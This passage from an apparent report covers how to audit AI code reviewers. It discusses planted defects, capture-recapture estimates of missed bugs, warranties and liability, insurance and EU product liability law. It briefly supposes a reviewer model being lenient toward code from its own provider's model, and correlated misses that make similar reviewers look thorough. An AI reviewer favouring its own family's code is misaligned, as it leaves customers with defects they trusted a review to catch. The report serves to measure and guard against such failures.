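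Old bugs are better to plant than invented ones because they are natural mistakes. A team can take a bug that customers once reported, restore the code as it was before the fix, and ask for a review. The bug should come from private code, since the model may have seen a public fix in training. Old bugs are still a biased sample, because they include only bugs that somebody eventually found.

The same method can check for leniency. The team plants the same kinds of defect in code by Claude and code by GPT, then checks whether the reviewer finds fewer in its own model's code. The method can also measure how well the tests catch defects, by counting how many of the planted defects make at least one test fail. All of this takes staff time. A planted defect that reaches the live product is a real bug, so the defects should stay on a copy of the code that nobody can merge.

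### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the lake's fish. Two code reviews can be used in the same way to estimate the number of defects, without a list of known defects.

Say reviewer A finds 30 defects, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60 percent. If B is equally good at finding the defects that A missed, its 24 are 60 percent of the total, so there are 40 defects. In general, the estimate is

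total = (A's findings × B's findings) / findings in common = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, so four remain.

The crucial assumption is that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. Related models tend to find the same obvious defects and miss the same subtle ones, which makes the lists overlap more than they should. The overlap makes both reviewers look thorough. With the same three counts, the real number of defects depends on the error correlation:

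| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Defects in all | Defects neither found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.26 | 48 | 12 |
| 0.36 | 55 | 19 |

The two positive correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, one for models from different families and one for models from the same family. These averages may not hold for code.

Song's experiment allows a direct check of the formula because the number of planted errors is known. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 102 errors, 17 of which neither model found. There were 150, and neither model found 65 of them.

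Other problems push the estimate up. Two specialists, such as a security reviewer and a performance reviewer, will have few findings in common even if they have found nearly everything. False positives also raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom report the same one. If five of A's 30 findings were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 40 to 33. The team therefore has to check the findings before making the estimate, and decide when two differently worded comments describe the same defect.

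When the two reviewers are similar models, the estimate is best read as a minimum. A team could improve it by choosing a very different second reviewer, such as a fuzz test or an experienced employee. The team could also plant defects, measure how often both reviewers miss the same ones, and use that correlation to correct the estimate. But if every model accepts multiplying yen by 100 as normal, that error will appear on neither list and won't affect the estimate.

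### Making the provider pay for misses

A customer who can't judge a review could instead ask the provider to pay part of the losses from a bad one. How much this helps depends on the size of the payment and how often the customer can prove that the review missed a problem.

Consider a provider that charges $20 per review. Of every 100 changes, 20 contain a defect, and the reviewer finds 70 percent of them. Spending $3 more per review would raise this to 85 percent. For 100 reviews, the provider would spend $300 to catch three more defects, or $100 each. It gains from doing so only if a missed defect costs it more than $100 on average:

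| Provider's promise | Average cost per miss if customers can prove half | Average cost per miss if customers can prove one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of the $20 fee | $10 | $2 |
| Warranty that pays $500 | $250 | $50 |
| Liability for the loss, $2,000 on average | $1,000 | $200 |
| The same liability, fully insured at a fixed premium | $0 | $0 |

The refund is too small to change the provider's choice, even if customers can prove every miss. The warranty changes it if customers can prove half of the misses, but not if they can prove only one in ten. Full liability changes it in both cases, unless insurance covers the provider's share of the cost.

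A large enough warranty also changes the incentive of a provider that sells the author model and earns $5 from a repeat review each time its reviewer catches a defect. If customers can prove half of the defects that the reviewer misses, then on average each defect the author model writes earns the provider $3.50 and costs it $75 in warranty payments.

Making the provider pay for mistakes its audit misses has side effects. The provider will report every suspicion if false alarms carry no charge, so the contract should charge for those too. The provider may also exclude payment code from the warranty, although that is where customers need it most. The customer's own staff may read the code less carefully if somebody else will pay for the mistakes.

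Proving that a reviewer missed a defect is easier than proving which model wrote it. The customer needs to keep the exact version reviewed and the reviewer's comments, then show that the version contained the defect and no comment mentioned it. The parties can still argue over whether it was a defect. If the payment company's rules for yen changed after the review, the reviewer did nothing wrong. If the shop's instructions never mentioned whole yen, the provider will say that the reviewer couldn't have known.

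### Insurance, contracts and European law

A promise to pay is worth no more than the customer can collect. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) analyses such promises from professionals who use AI and agree to pay if they fail to catch its errors. A skilled provider expects to pay less often than an unskilled one, so the promise costs it less, and clients can use the promise as a sign of skill. If an insurer charges both providers the same premium, clients can no longer judge skill from the insured part of the promise.

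In Bauer's model, the range of jobs for which the promise separates skilled from unskilled providers is proportional to, at most,

W + (1 + λ)·q·K

where W is the provider's own capital, K is the insurer's, λ is the insurer's markup, and q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how skilled the provider is. With $2 million of its own, $8 million from an insurer and no audits, a provider gets the same range as it would with no insurance. If audits reveal its skill half of the time and the markup is 25 percent, the sum is $7 million and the range is 3.5 times as wide. An insurer that tested AI reviewers with planted defects before setting its premiums could play a similar role, though Bauer's model concerns people's skills.

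Some businesses will find they have no cover. Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI began appearing in general liability insurance in January 2026. Insurers also sell separate AI liability policies, with total limits in the tens of millions.

AI providers' contracts mostly limit the provider's liability. Business software contracts usually disclaim most warranties and cap damages, often at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms had such caps in 2025. Under such a cap, a team that spends $13,000 a month on a coding agent and reviews could recover at most $156,000, even if a missed defect cost it $1 million. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

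The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data without proving negligence, and a contract can't remove that right. A court can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect too difficult to prove.

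The directive would not help with the yen error, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It would help a patient injured by defective software in a medical pump. The obvious company to sue is the pump's manufacturer, whichever model wrote the code. It is less clear whether the patient could also sue a company that only reviewed the code, since that company's product isn't part of the pump.

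### Cost, coverage and human review

| Check | Main cost | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests based on the request | Little, and almost nothing to repeat | Cases that somebody thought of | Everything else |
| Proof | Computing, and expert time for the specification | Every input within the stated limits | Rules missing from the specification |
| Planted defects | Staff time to make and track them | The reviewer's recall on similar defects | Natural defects that look right |
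| Overlap | A second review, and matching the findings | A rough count of undiscovered defects | Defects that neither reviewer can see |
| Warranty or liability | Probably a higher price | Losses that the customer can prove | Defects that nobody traces |

Proofs now take far less work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years, while Anthropic described the work on all 123 libraries as taking a few weeks. Proofs still make most sense for code that many programs share and that has a clear specification, such as a compression library. Code for a company's refund policy changes too often, but estimating how much two reviews of it overlap on a sample is affordable. At the prices in the first section, a second review of 40 pull requests would cost $40 to $60 with Bugbot or $600 to $1,000 with Anthropic's Code Review, plus the time to compare the findings.

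Human reviewers are most useful when a check depends on something outside the code. An accountant at the shop may not understand the payment program, but can see that a ¥2,000 purchase shouldn't cost ¥200,000. People can also read a specification that is far shorter than the program or its proof. Lim and colleagues checked their automatically generated harnesses against each library's documentation by hand. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because the harnesses would have been too large to review properly.

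People also decide which findings are real and worth fixing. Anthropic (2026) uses outside security firms to check the vulnerabilities Claude finds in open-source software before reporting them to the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent.
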